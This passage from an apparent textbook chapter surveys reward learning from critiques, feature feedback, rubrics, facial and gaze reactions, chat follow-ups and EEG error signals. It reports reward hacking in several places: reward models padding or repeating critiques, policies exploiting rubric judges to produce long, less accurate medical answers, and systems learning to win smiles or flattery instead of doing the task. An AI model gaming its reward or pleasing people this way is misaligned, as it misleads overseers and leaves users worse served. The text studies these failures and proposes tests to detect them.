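Critiques can also train the reward model itself. A reward model that only has to pick the better of two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also rewards it for writing critiques that resemble human ones. At first the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many points. Penalising extra points worked better for a while, but late in training the model began to repeat the same critique. The developers then told the judge scoring the critiques to check for repetition first. The accuracy of the final choice fell while the reward for critiques rose, which is a reason to track accuracy as well when rewarding similarity to human critiques.

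### When finer feedback is worth its cost

More detailed labels can produce a worse reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One reward model learned the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined them into a rating. The direct model predicted people's ratings better, and its labels would have cost less. When people compared the images that the two kinds of model favoured, they preferred each kind's images about a quarter of the time and were unsure the rest of the time.

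AI models supplied the attribute scores, which may not have matched what people saw. The attributes may also have been the wrong ones. To test this second explanation, Collins and colleagues made up a target that depended only on three known attributes. Training on those three worked better than training on the overall verdict, adding more attributes hardly helped, and training only on other attributes did much worse.

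The time and money this feedback takes depend on whether the person has to do extra work. In the same study, people took about 53 seconds to choose the better image overall and 186 seconds to answer eight questions about the images' attributes. They were unsure which image was funnier 98.6% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' study, marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as six comparisons among four answers. Writing an answer from scratch took 15 minutes.

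Marking the first error in a solution can take almost no extra work. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, people already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so the interface only has to record where they found it. For attribute labels, developers can run a small pilot in which people give both an overall verdict and the detailed labels, then keep only the questions whose answers help predict the verdict.

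## Feedback about features of good behaviour

People can also say which features of behaviour matter to them, such as a robot's distance from a table.

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a room, and the features are its distances from the table, a laptop and people. One path stays far from all three and scores 1 on each feature, while another passes close to all three and scores 0 on each. The learner starts with three equally likely reward functions, each with a weight of 3 on a different feature and 0 on the other two. With β = 1, the person picks the first path with probability 0.95 under all three, so the choice doesn't show which feature the person cares about.

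The person then adds, "because it kept away from the table." Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, treat the named feature f as a second choice:

P(f | R) = e^(β·|θ_f·Δ_f|) / Σ e^(β·|θ_i·Δ_i|)

Here θ_f is the feature's weight, Δ_f is the difference between the two paths on that feature, and the sum covers all the features. Someone who cares only about the table names the table with probability 0.91, and someone who cares only about the laptop or only about people names it with probability 0.05. The posteriors for the table, laptop and people are therefore 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05.

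This can change what the robot does next. Suppose the next trip offers one path that avoids only the table and another that avoids the laptop and people. With the comparison alone, the paths' expected returns are 1 and 2, so the robot takes the second. With the remark as well, the returns are 2.73 and 0.27, so it takes the first.

The absolute value has to apply to the weight as well as the difference. The main formula in the paper applies it only to the difference, which implies that people are least likely to name a feature they strongly dislike. The version Basu and colleagues fitted to pilot data avoids this problem.

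### Naming the deciding feature

Basu and colleagues tested feature questions on driving styles, using seven features such as speed and distance from other cars. Ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked which feature was most responsible for their preference. In ten new situations, they preferred the driving learned with the extra question 74% of the time, although each comparison with that question took more work to answer.

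In a pilot study, people also compared more reliably when they had to name a feature, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. Having to name one may have made them look more carefully, but the algorithm also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

Letting people answer "I don't know" helps. In a simulation with one true reward function, this option raised the final probability of the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When the algorithm also tried to predict these answers while choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003.

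### Inferring that other features don't matter

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) asks people comparing two options to describe the features that matter, and infers that the other features don't. The learner can then create more comparisons by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the same winner. For example, if two mushrooms differ in six features and a person mentions two, swapping the other four in every combination turns one comparison into sixteen.

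The inference can produce wrong labels. In the coffee example, one of the swaps produces a path that avoids only the table, and labels it better than a path that avoids the laptop and people, which the person never said. If their weights are 3 for the table and 2 for each of the other features, the table does matter most, but the new label is wrong because the first path is worth 3 and the second is worth 4. A builder can reduce this risk by asking whether the other features made no difference or just less of a difference.

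Peng and colleagues combined the swaps with questions about which option was better on each feature. In simulations, their method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than the standard method, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task in which GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from real people's descriptions.

They then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and the method again did best. People who judged every feature took longer and felt more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase in time or frustration, though a real increase could easily go undetected in groups of 12. The researchers gave everyone the reward function to apply, so the study shows that people can report preferences they were given, but it doesn't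 show whether they know which features drive their own.

### Teaching a missing feature

A person can't pick out a feature that the system doesn't have. Suppose someone pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop, but the robot has no feature for distance from laptops. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) detects this by estimating β from the push. If no weighting of the existing features explains the push well, the estimate is low, and the robot asks the person to teach it a feature. A clumsy push can also give a low estimate, so it makes sense to ask first whether a feature is missing.

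The person teaches the feature with traces. For each one, they place the arm above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. Each state in a trace should have a higher value than every later state, so a trace with 39 states, about the average in the experiments, provides 741 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. It also learns to give similar values to the starts of different traces, and similar values to their ends.

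A trace doesn't show whether being near the laptop is good or bad. The robot therefore uses the push it couldn't explain to set the new feature's weight. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the task to show how the features trade off.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to those taught by experts than to untrained ones. Rewards built on the participants' features were also more accurate than rewards learned directly from expert demonstrations, although experts supplied the corrections that set the weights. Bobu and colleagues told the participants which features to teach, and they acknowledge that people may not know how to teach something as abstract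 as comfort.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function by hand also states which features matter, and may leave some out. As described earlier, a learner can treat such a proxy reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the likelihood, which rises with the true return of the behaviour that the written function produces in the test environment:

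P(R̃ | R, M) ∝ e^(β·E[R(ξ)])

Here R̃ is the written reward function, R is the true one, M is the test environment, and ξ is a trajectory that the robot would follow in M if it optimised R̃.

In the rug example, suppose the designer gives 3 points for reaching the far side, subtracts 1 for the full detour, and doesn't mention rugs. A robot that follows this function literally will cross the rug. But if the designer tested the function only in rooms without rugs, it is equally likely under all three candidates, so their posteriors stay at 0.33 each. Crossing then has an expected return of 0.67 and going around has a return of 2, so a robot that maximises expected return goes around.

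If the test room did have a rug, the same function is evidence that the rug is harmless. Suppose the designer could also have written a function that sent the robot around the rug. The designer's choice of the one that sent it across gives posteriors of 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02, and an expected return of 2.38 for crossing, so the robot crosses. A reward function that doesn't mention rugs is informative about them only if the designer had a chance to see what the robot would do with one. A builder who uses this method therefore has to record where the designer tested the reward.

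In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Maximising the expected return may not keep it out of the lava, because if it assigns equal probability to a bonus and a penalty for lava, the two average to zero and it drives straight through. The researchers therefore had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions.

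In simulation, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even without a feature for lava. It did worse when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. Its caution would also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The experiments used simulated designers, so they don't show how well the likelihood describes real ones.

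Writing a single reward function that works in every environment is hard. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has the designer write a separate one for each environment and combines them as independent evidence about the same true reward.

### Rubrics and scored attributes

Developers of language models can have people or a judge model score every response on the same attributes, such as correctness and conciseness. They can also write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". A judge model checks each criterion, and the usual reward is

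R = Σ w·s / Σ w⁺

where w is a criterion's weight, s is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and the lower sum includes only the positive weights.

This is also a weighted sum of features, so it helps only if it includes the right features, as with the image attributes in Collins and colleagues' study.

Rubric rewards can improve models on tasks where no program can check the answer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small Qwen model with rubric rewards raised its average score across seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. Fine-tuning on example answers did almost as well, reaching 45.0.

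The source of the rubric matters a lot. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, often because the worse one is longer or better formatted. They measured how often judge models agreed with people about which response was better.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
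| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Rubrics generated by five automatic methods included only 26–54% of the criteria in human-written rubrics, and most of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. For example, one user asked for code to convert every possible database query to another format, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the response to say so. The generated rubric required particular software libraries, so it favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle every case.

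Generating more rubrics didn't help. Newer models may write better ones, but a builder should compare a sample with human-written rubrics before relying on model-written rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that giving a model human-written rubrics for similar questions made its own rubrics more like those people write.

### How models exploit rubrics

A policy can exploit its judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, but with a better judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake by GPT-4o-mini was to accept a response that met only one of two requirements.

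A better judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. When the three strong models used the rubric, they rated the model trained with the better judge higher than the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they rated the original model higher on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

Another problem with the weighted sum is that a response can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and a response meets all but the one that requires an emergency referral. It scores 0.9. If the criteria instead form two groups of five, and a group counts only when the response meets all five, the same response scores 0.5.

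*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on the weighted sum raised the rubric score of medical answers from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on physicians' separate criteria for whether an answer suits the user's situation fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A version with grouped criteria and explicit conditions for failure scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model.

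A builder can test for this weakness before training by editing answers and checking how the reward changes. In the same study, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

### What people leave out

People may omit a criterion because they take it for granted. For example, they list the facts that an answer should include, but may not think to add that it should contain no false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their training rubrics rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Most of those rubrics were generated automatically. In a set written by physicians, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%.

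Expert review doesn't necessarily catch such omissions. In *PRBench* (2025), a collection of rubrics for law and finance, experts agreed on the validity of the criteria 93.9% of the time, but they were judging only the criteria already listed, not whether any were missing. Asking for unstated requirements works better. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to include requirements such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people, even when they were unstated. Another way to find missing criteria is to show people a response that meets every criterion but is still bad, and ask what is wrong with it.

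Some criteria are missing because people can't put them into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this matters on 42 tasks, such as predicting which stories readers upvote or which papers win prizes. For each task, they trained one model on scores for written criteria and another on those scores and the text itself. They measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.50.

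For the upvoted stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that adding more would raise it to at most 0.668. The model that read the text scored 0.792, and they estimated that it would still score about 0.73 without the help of irrelevant cues. Criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

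Language models wrote and applied these criteria, so the gap does not directly measure what people can express. But when two people examined texts that only the full model rated highly, they often noticed a twist or a new idea, which are easy to name but hard to define for a judge. Upvotes and citations also reflect popularity, so someone building a reward function may not want to reward everything that the criteria miss.

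The gap can still lead to worse choices. When the two models picked different papers as the most likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. So it makes sense to collect some overall comparisons or ratings alongside a rubric, and train a second reward model on them. Where the two reward models disagree, a person can check whether the rubric lacks a criterion or the second model has learned an irrelevant cue.

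## Gaze, facial expressions and conversational reactions

People react when a system falls short of their standards, even if they can't put those standards into words. They frown at a robot, skip the rest of an answer, or ask a chatbot the same question again. People rarely mean these reactions as instructions, so the system's designers have to work out what the reactions imply about the reward.

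The general procedure has four steps.

1. Record people's reactions as they watch a system do a task with a known reward function.
2. Match each reaction to the event that caused it, allowing for people who react late or see the event coming.
3. Train a model to predict an event's reward from the reaction alone. If the model could also see the task, it might learn the task instead of the reactions.
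4. Use the model on tasks where the reward function is unknown.

Suppose the first task shows that people frown after 5% of harmless events, 15% of mildly bad ones and 40% of very bad ones. If the three are equally likely beforehand and someone frowns as the robot crosses the rug, the posteriors for harmless, mildly bad and very bad are 0.08, 0.25 and 0.67. If they don't frown, the posteriors are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so not frowning is only weak evidence. People also frown for unrelated reasons, such as something on their phones. If that adds 10 percentage points to all three rates, the posteriors after a frown are 0.17, 0.28 and 0.56.

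### Watching faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues followed this procedure with a simulated taxi. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched it drive. Their pay depended on its score, so they had a reason to want it to score well. To avoid deliberate signals, the researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

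The six researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each recording next to a version of the game with disguised objects, then ranked the three kinds of object. On average they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scored 78%, and one did worse than guessing.

They then trained a neural network on head movements and facial muscle activity from before each event until after it. On held-out episodes from the same people, the network ranked the objects significantly better than chance. In a live test, the taxi adjusted its policy to the reactions of ten new people and beat a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. A random policy is easy to beat, and three kinds of object allow only six rankings, but the network did work on people it had not been trained on.

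To test transfer, the researchers also had 14 of the original participants watch a robot arm that was supposed to put cans in a recycling bin. They averaged the network's estimate of how positive each face was over the whole attempt, because people seemed to react to the complete movement, and then averaged across viewers. The resulting ranking of eight attempts correlated with the true ranking at 0.70 (Kendall's τ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that reactions can carry over between tasks, although there were only eight attempts and the network had trained on the same people's faces.

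Everyone in the study sat in a quiet room with money at stake and nothing else to look at. At home, people watch a robot only some of the time. The network also doesn't model how people's expectations change. For example, someone used to a clumsy robot may smile at a mediocre attempt.

### Where people look

A fixation, a pause of the eyes in one place, shows what a person is attending to but not whether they approve of it. For example, people look at a mug when they want it, but also when it is about to fall.

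Gaze is therefore most useful alongside a signal that does show approval, such as a demonstration. If someone puts a spoon midway between a plate and a cup, the robot can't tell which of the two determines where the spoon belongs. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019) found that demonstrators mostly look at the object they are moving or the object that serves as its reference point. If people look at the reference object three times as often as the other one, a glance at the plate raises the probability that the plate matters from 0.50 to 0.75. In the study, gaze improved reward inference on a simple placement task, and it helped more when people demonstrated on video than when they guided the robot's arm.

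The equipment also affects where people look. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that people watch the controls more when a device restricts their movement or view. Builders should therefore fit a separate gaze model for each device. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), a person wearing eye-tracking glasses looks at one of several objects to show a humanoid robot which one they mean, so the robot doesn't have to infer approval.

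### How people read

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) gave reward models for text predictions of reading behaviour, such as how long readers spend on each word. A separate network, trained on older eye-tracking data, made these predictions from the text. The best version for each dataset raised a Llama model's accuracy at picking the preferred response from 65.5% to 71.5% on one dataset and from 53.3% to 62.4% on the other. Because nobody tracked readers of these responses, the gain can't come from what a reader thought of a particular response. It may come from better information about which words readers find important or difficult. Replacing the predictions with the output of a network trained on something unrelated would test whether gaze is responsible.

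In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, with ordinary webcams, the gaze of 59 online workers who questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. From these recordings, they predicted which of two responses each worker preferred, then trained eight small language models on the predictions. The last column shows how much this training improved the models' responses, as rated by GPT-4.1-mini on a ten-point scale.

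| Information used | Accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and text length | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and text length | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze, mouse and text length | 64.2% | 0.19 |

People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read more of it. Mouse data was informative partly because people had to scroll through long responses. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but the trained models worse, perhaps because the models learned noise from the webcam data. The accuracies in the last three rows are probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features partly using the choices they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%.

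Such a predictor works only on responses that someone has already read, so it can't score new ones during reinforcement learning. Developers can instead use it to label logged pairs of responses and train an ordinary reward model on the labels.

### How long people take to choose

The time someone takes to choose can indicate how strong their preference is, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better. But some people are generally faster than others, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's choices, and uses only their order.

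Their method ranks the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest and puts a fixed score of zero at the end. The model's score for each comparison is s, the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The probability of the ranking is

P = Π e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(sₖ)

where the product runs over the comparisons j, and each sum covers j, everything ranked below it, and the zero. With a single comparison, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

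Suppose a cyclist chooses between one pair of routes in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the reward gap is 2 for the fast choice and 0.5 for the slow one, the ranking has a probability of 0.46. If the gaps are swapped, the probability is 0.14. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two choices a joint probability of 0.55 either way, so it can't be used to determine which preference is stronger.

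With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match the Bradley–Terry model. Real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses, did not help. The annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, so the recorded times included much more than the choice. Ranking the comparisons by how much four annotators agreed worked better, raising the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. Anyone who wants to use response times should record when the choice is made, before asking any other question, and account for the length of the text.

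### Reactions in conversation

Chatbot users react in words, usually in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these reactions into praise, rephrased requests, requests for clarification, and complaints with or without a correction. Users may also leave the conversation. Each of these reactions can be misleading, as in the earlier example of the email about a meeting.

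| Reaction | Example | Likely meaning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Write a brief note about the meeting" | The draft was too long | The user changed their mind |
| Complaint | "It's on Friday" | The day was wrong | The user never gave the day |
| Clarification | "Which Thursday?" | A detail was missing | The user is curious |
| Thanks | "Perfect" | The draft was useful | The user is being polite |
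| Leaving | No further message | The user had what they needed | The user gave up |

Users often leave a conversation after an answer, and their reason is hard to interpret. Even in a collection of about 20,000 conversations chosen because they seemed to contain feedback, about 6,000 ended after a single response. If, for example, 70% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied users leave after an answer, leaving is only 1.4 times as likely after a good answer as after a bad one. A developer can look for further evidence, such as whether the user copied the text or came back later with the same question.

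Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues count requests for more detail as negative feedback, which explains some of the gap. Automatic labelling also misses a lot of feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of what Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand.

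### Training on follow-up messages

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 chatbot responses, each graded on a four-point scale based on the user's reaction. The model beat much larger reward models on a test in which the worse answer has the more attractive style (69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of the others), but did worse than most of them on the original RewardBench.

They also found that a few misleading complaints can make a reward model much less accurate. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the reward model's accuracy at preferring justified refusals was 28.5% instead of 90.4%. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models that did not refuse inappropriate requests.

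Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-ups without a reward model. They show the language model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its original response:

A = log π(token | conversation, follow-up) − log π(token | conversation)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the response. If the user replies "Skip the greeting", the probability of "I hope you are well" falls, so A is negative and training makes the greeting less likely. If the user asks about something unrelated, A is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

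Training on 14,000 real conversations improved an eight-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The conversations came from a set filtered for feedback. With unfiltered conversations, the larger model gained less and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

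Liu and colleagues had less success. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses that had drawn negative feedback, either using the feedback or starting from scratch, and fine-tuned two small models on the results. Including the feedback raised scores in three of four comparisons on short questions, but lowered them in all four on longer, more complex requests. They suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

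Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem is how researchers evaluate such feedback. When they planted errors in good responses, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. When only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time. The judge often missed the same errors as the model it was judging.

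On real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for this model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. This evidence is weaker because the test asked whether a revision addressed the feedback, which favours revisions written with the feedback in view, and because the automatic verdicts agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also only revised individual responses, without training a model on them. Still, the planted errors make a good case for checking whether a specific complaint has been fixed, instead of only asking a judge which response is better.

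Some feedback applies only to one user. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a shared reward model shouldn't learn that all pasta recipes should be vegan. An automatic filter in the same study classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to everyone who asks the same question.

### Differences between people

A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, depending on the person and the situation. Cui and colleagues cite evidence that people from different cultures read faces differently and warn that a reaction model may work worse for groups with few members in its training data.

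A smile is stronger evidence of a good event from some people than from others. If one person smiles after 50% of good events and 40% of bad ones, their smile is 1.25 times as likely after a good event as after a bad one. If another smiles after 10% of good events and 1% of bad ones, their smile is ten times as likely after a good event. A builder can estimate these rates by showing each new user a few events of known value. People also read differently. In Chang and colleagues' study, some workers read steadily to the end, some went back over earlier text, and some barely read the response.

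A shared reward model should therefore learn from many people. When Peng and colleagues held the amount of feedback data constant, the reward models performed better when that data came from ten times as many users.

### Consent

People who press a rating button have chosen to give feedback, but they can't easily stop themselves from frowning, and they may not know that a website is recording their mouse activity. They have even less control over bodily signals such as EEG.

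Telling people exactly how a system will use their reactions may change those reactions. Cui and colleagues obtained consent to the recording, withheld its purpose, and explained it afterwards. That can be acceptable in a short, supervised experiment, but not in a product that records people every day. A product should ask for separate permissions to use the camera for its ordinary work and to train on people's reactions, and it should work equally well for people who refuse the training. It can also store less data, as Chang and colleagues did by keeping the gaze positions but not the video. A camera in a home also records visitors who haven't consented, so the system should discard faces it can't match to a consenting user.

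### Learning to please

A system rewarded for people's reactions may learn to get pleasant reactions instead of doing the task well. If a robot drops a plate and then tells a joke, the person may smile, and a reward model that uses only facial expressions will score the accident as a success. GPT-4o's flattery is the same problem, but a system that can track facial expressions gets feedback on every sentence, even from people who never press a feedback button. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use such feedback to make advertising and political messages more persuasive.

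People can also manipulate these systems. Someone who knows that a robot responds to faces can frown on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually steer a chatbot towards unsafe behaviour through their follow-up messages.

Before training, a builder can show people two recordings of the same dropped plate, one with a joke afterwards and one without. If the reward model gives the recording with the joke a higher score, it is rewarding charm. During training, the builder should measure task success without using people's reactions, for example by counting broken plates, and stop training if reactions improve but task success does not.

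## Brain and body signals

When someone sees a robot make a mistake, the electrical activity of their brain changes within about half a second, even if their facial expression doesn't. Researchers call this change an error-related potential. It also occurs after people's own mistakes. *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a response to actions that don't match what the person expects.

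Electroencephalography (EEG) measures this activity through electrodes, small metal discs on the scalp. Iturrate and colleagues averaged many recordings made after errors and subtracted the average for correct actions. The difference peaked about 300 milliseconds after the device moved and reached a low point at about 500 milliseconds, most clearly over the front and middle of the head. A single recording is much harder to interpret because it also contains signals from blinks, muscles and other brain activity.

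### From an observed action to a reward

Iturrate and colleagues used the signal to teach a device where a person wanted it to go.

1. The person watches the device make about 350 moves towards a known target, about 20% of them deliberately wrong. This calibration takes 25 minutes on average.
2. A program takes the signal from eight electrodes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after each move. It keeps the few dozen measurements that best separate errors from correct moves, and fits a classifier for that person.
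3. The device starts again with random moves and a target that only the person knows. After each move, the classifier decides whether the person saw an error. The reward r is −1 if so and +1 otherwise.
4. The device updates its estimate of the action's value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1·(r + 0.4·max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers every action b available there. All the values start at zero, so the first decoded error lowers an action's value to −0.1. The factor 0.4 gives later rewards little weight, which suits feedback that already reflects where a move leads, like the key presses in TAMER.

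Twelve able-bodied people taught a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. The classifiers were right 72.5–74.3% of the time on average. In 100 moves, the devices reached about 12 targets, compared with 2.3 for random moves. The arms also learned to reach targets that had not appeared during calibration. The classifiers could not tell moves in one direction from moves in another, which suggests that they were not just picking up eye movements. But the arms had only 13 possible positions, so each person judged the same moves many times and the decoding errors could average out.

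*Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) distinguishes between using this signal to adapt a machine's behaviour and using it to correct a single action. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) tested the second use. A robot began to reach for one of two objects while a person wearing 48 electrodes watched. If a classifier detected an error signal in the next 800 milliseconds of EEG, the robot switched to the other object.

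The researchers analysed four people who controlled the robot this way. Even when they trained the classifier on whole sessions afterwards, it was right only 64% of the time. The robot's first choice was right in 70% of trials, so following such a classifier would lead the robot to the right object less often than keeping its first choice. This is partly because the researchers set the threshold to catch more errors, even though this caused more false alarms, since a missed error could injure someone.

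When the robot misread the person, the person's brain responded again, often more strongly. Accuracy on this second response was 74% overall, and 87% when the robot had just abandoned a correct choice. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues measured this only in recordings, but the result suggests a useful design in which the robot shows what it has understood and waits for a second reaction.

### When most decoded errors are false alarms

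Even a much better decoder produces many false alarms when mistakes are rare. Suppose it is right 80% of the time on both errors and correct actions, and 10% of actions are errors. Out of 1,000 actions, it gives these results:

| Actions | Decoded as errors | Decoded as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 errors | 80 | 20 |
| 900 correct actions | 180 | 720 |

Only 80 of the 260 decoded errors (31%) are real. If the robot improves until 1% of its actions are errors, the share of decoded errors that are real falls to 4%.

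Taking the majority of three independent readings raises the decoder's accuracy to 89.6%, and the share of decoded errors that are real to 49%. Counting the readings that indicate an error is better, because a majority vote treats two and three the same. The probability of a real error is 88% if all three readings indicate one, but 31% if only two do, the same as after a single reading. The readings also have to be independent. Those from three people watching the same action nearly are, but those from three electrodes on one head are not, nor are repeated readings from one person watching a replay, who knows what is coming.

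The effect on the learner depends on whether it acts on single readings or averages over many. A robot should rarely undo an action or halt after a single decoded error. With this decoder, each "error" reading multiplies the odds of a real error by four, and each "correct" reading divides them by four. The odds start at 1 to 9, so a real error becomes more likely than not only when "error" readings outnumber "correct" ones by at least two.

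Averaging repeated signals for the same action reduces the effect of decoding errors. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a decoder that is right 80% of the time, a correct action earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one −0.6, however rare wrong actions are. This is why decoders with an accuracy of about 73% were good enough for Iturrate and colleagues' devices. In a task where the robot seldom meets the same situation twice, the reward model has to average by generalising across similar situations.

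For a reward model, the decoder's mistakes belong in the likelihood:

P(decoded error | R) = 0.8·e + 0.2·(1 − e)

Here e is the probability that the person would see the action as an error if R were their reward function. In the rug example, crossing is an error if it is mildly or very bad, because going around would have been better. If e is 1 in those two cases and 0 if crossing is harmless, decoding an error as the robot crosses gives posteriors of 0.11 for harmless, 0.44 for mildly bad and 0.44 for very bad. A stop gave 0.04, 0.22 and 0.74, so the decoded error is weaker evidence that crossing is bad and, unlike the stop, doesn't help distinguish mildly bad from very bad.

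Many decoders output the probability that an action was an error, which depends on how common errors were in the training data. If half the training examples were errors but only 10% of actions are errors in use, an output of 0.8 corresponds to a real probability of 0.31. The builder should correct for this difference in error rates before using the output as a probability.

### Speeding up reinforcement learning

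In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), five people watched a program play simple games at one move every 1.5 seconds. When an EEG decoder trained on an egg-catching game was applied to a maze game, it ranked a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct move 81% of the time, compared with 89% for a decoder trained on the maze itself. A builder can therefore calibrate a decoder on an easy task where the right moves are known, then use it on another task.

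Asking for a reaction to every move during training took about 2,070 readings per person. Xu and colleagues reduced this to about 506 by showing people 20 games before training instead. They fitted a reward function to the decoded reactions, using the same likelihoods that Cui and Niekum use for "good" and "bad" segments. Like KTO, the training objective gives little influence to labels that look badly wrong. The program learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as it did without feedback.

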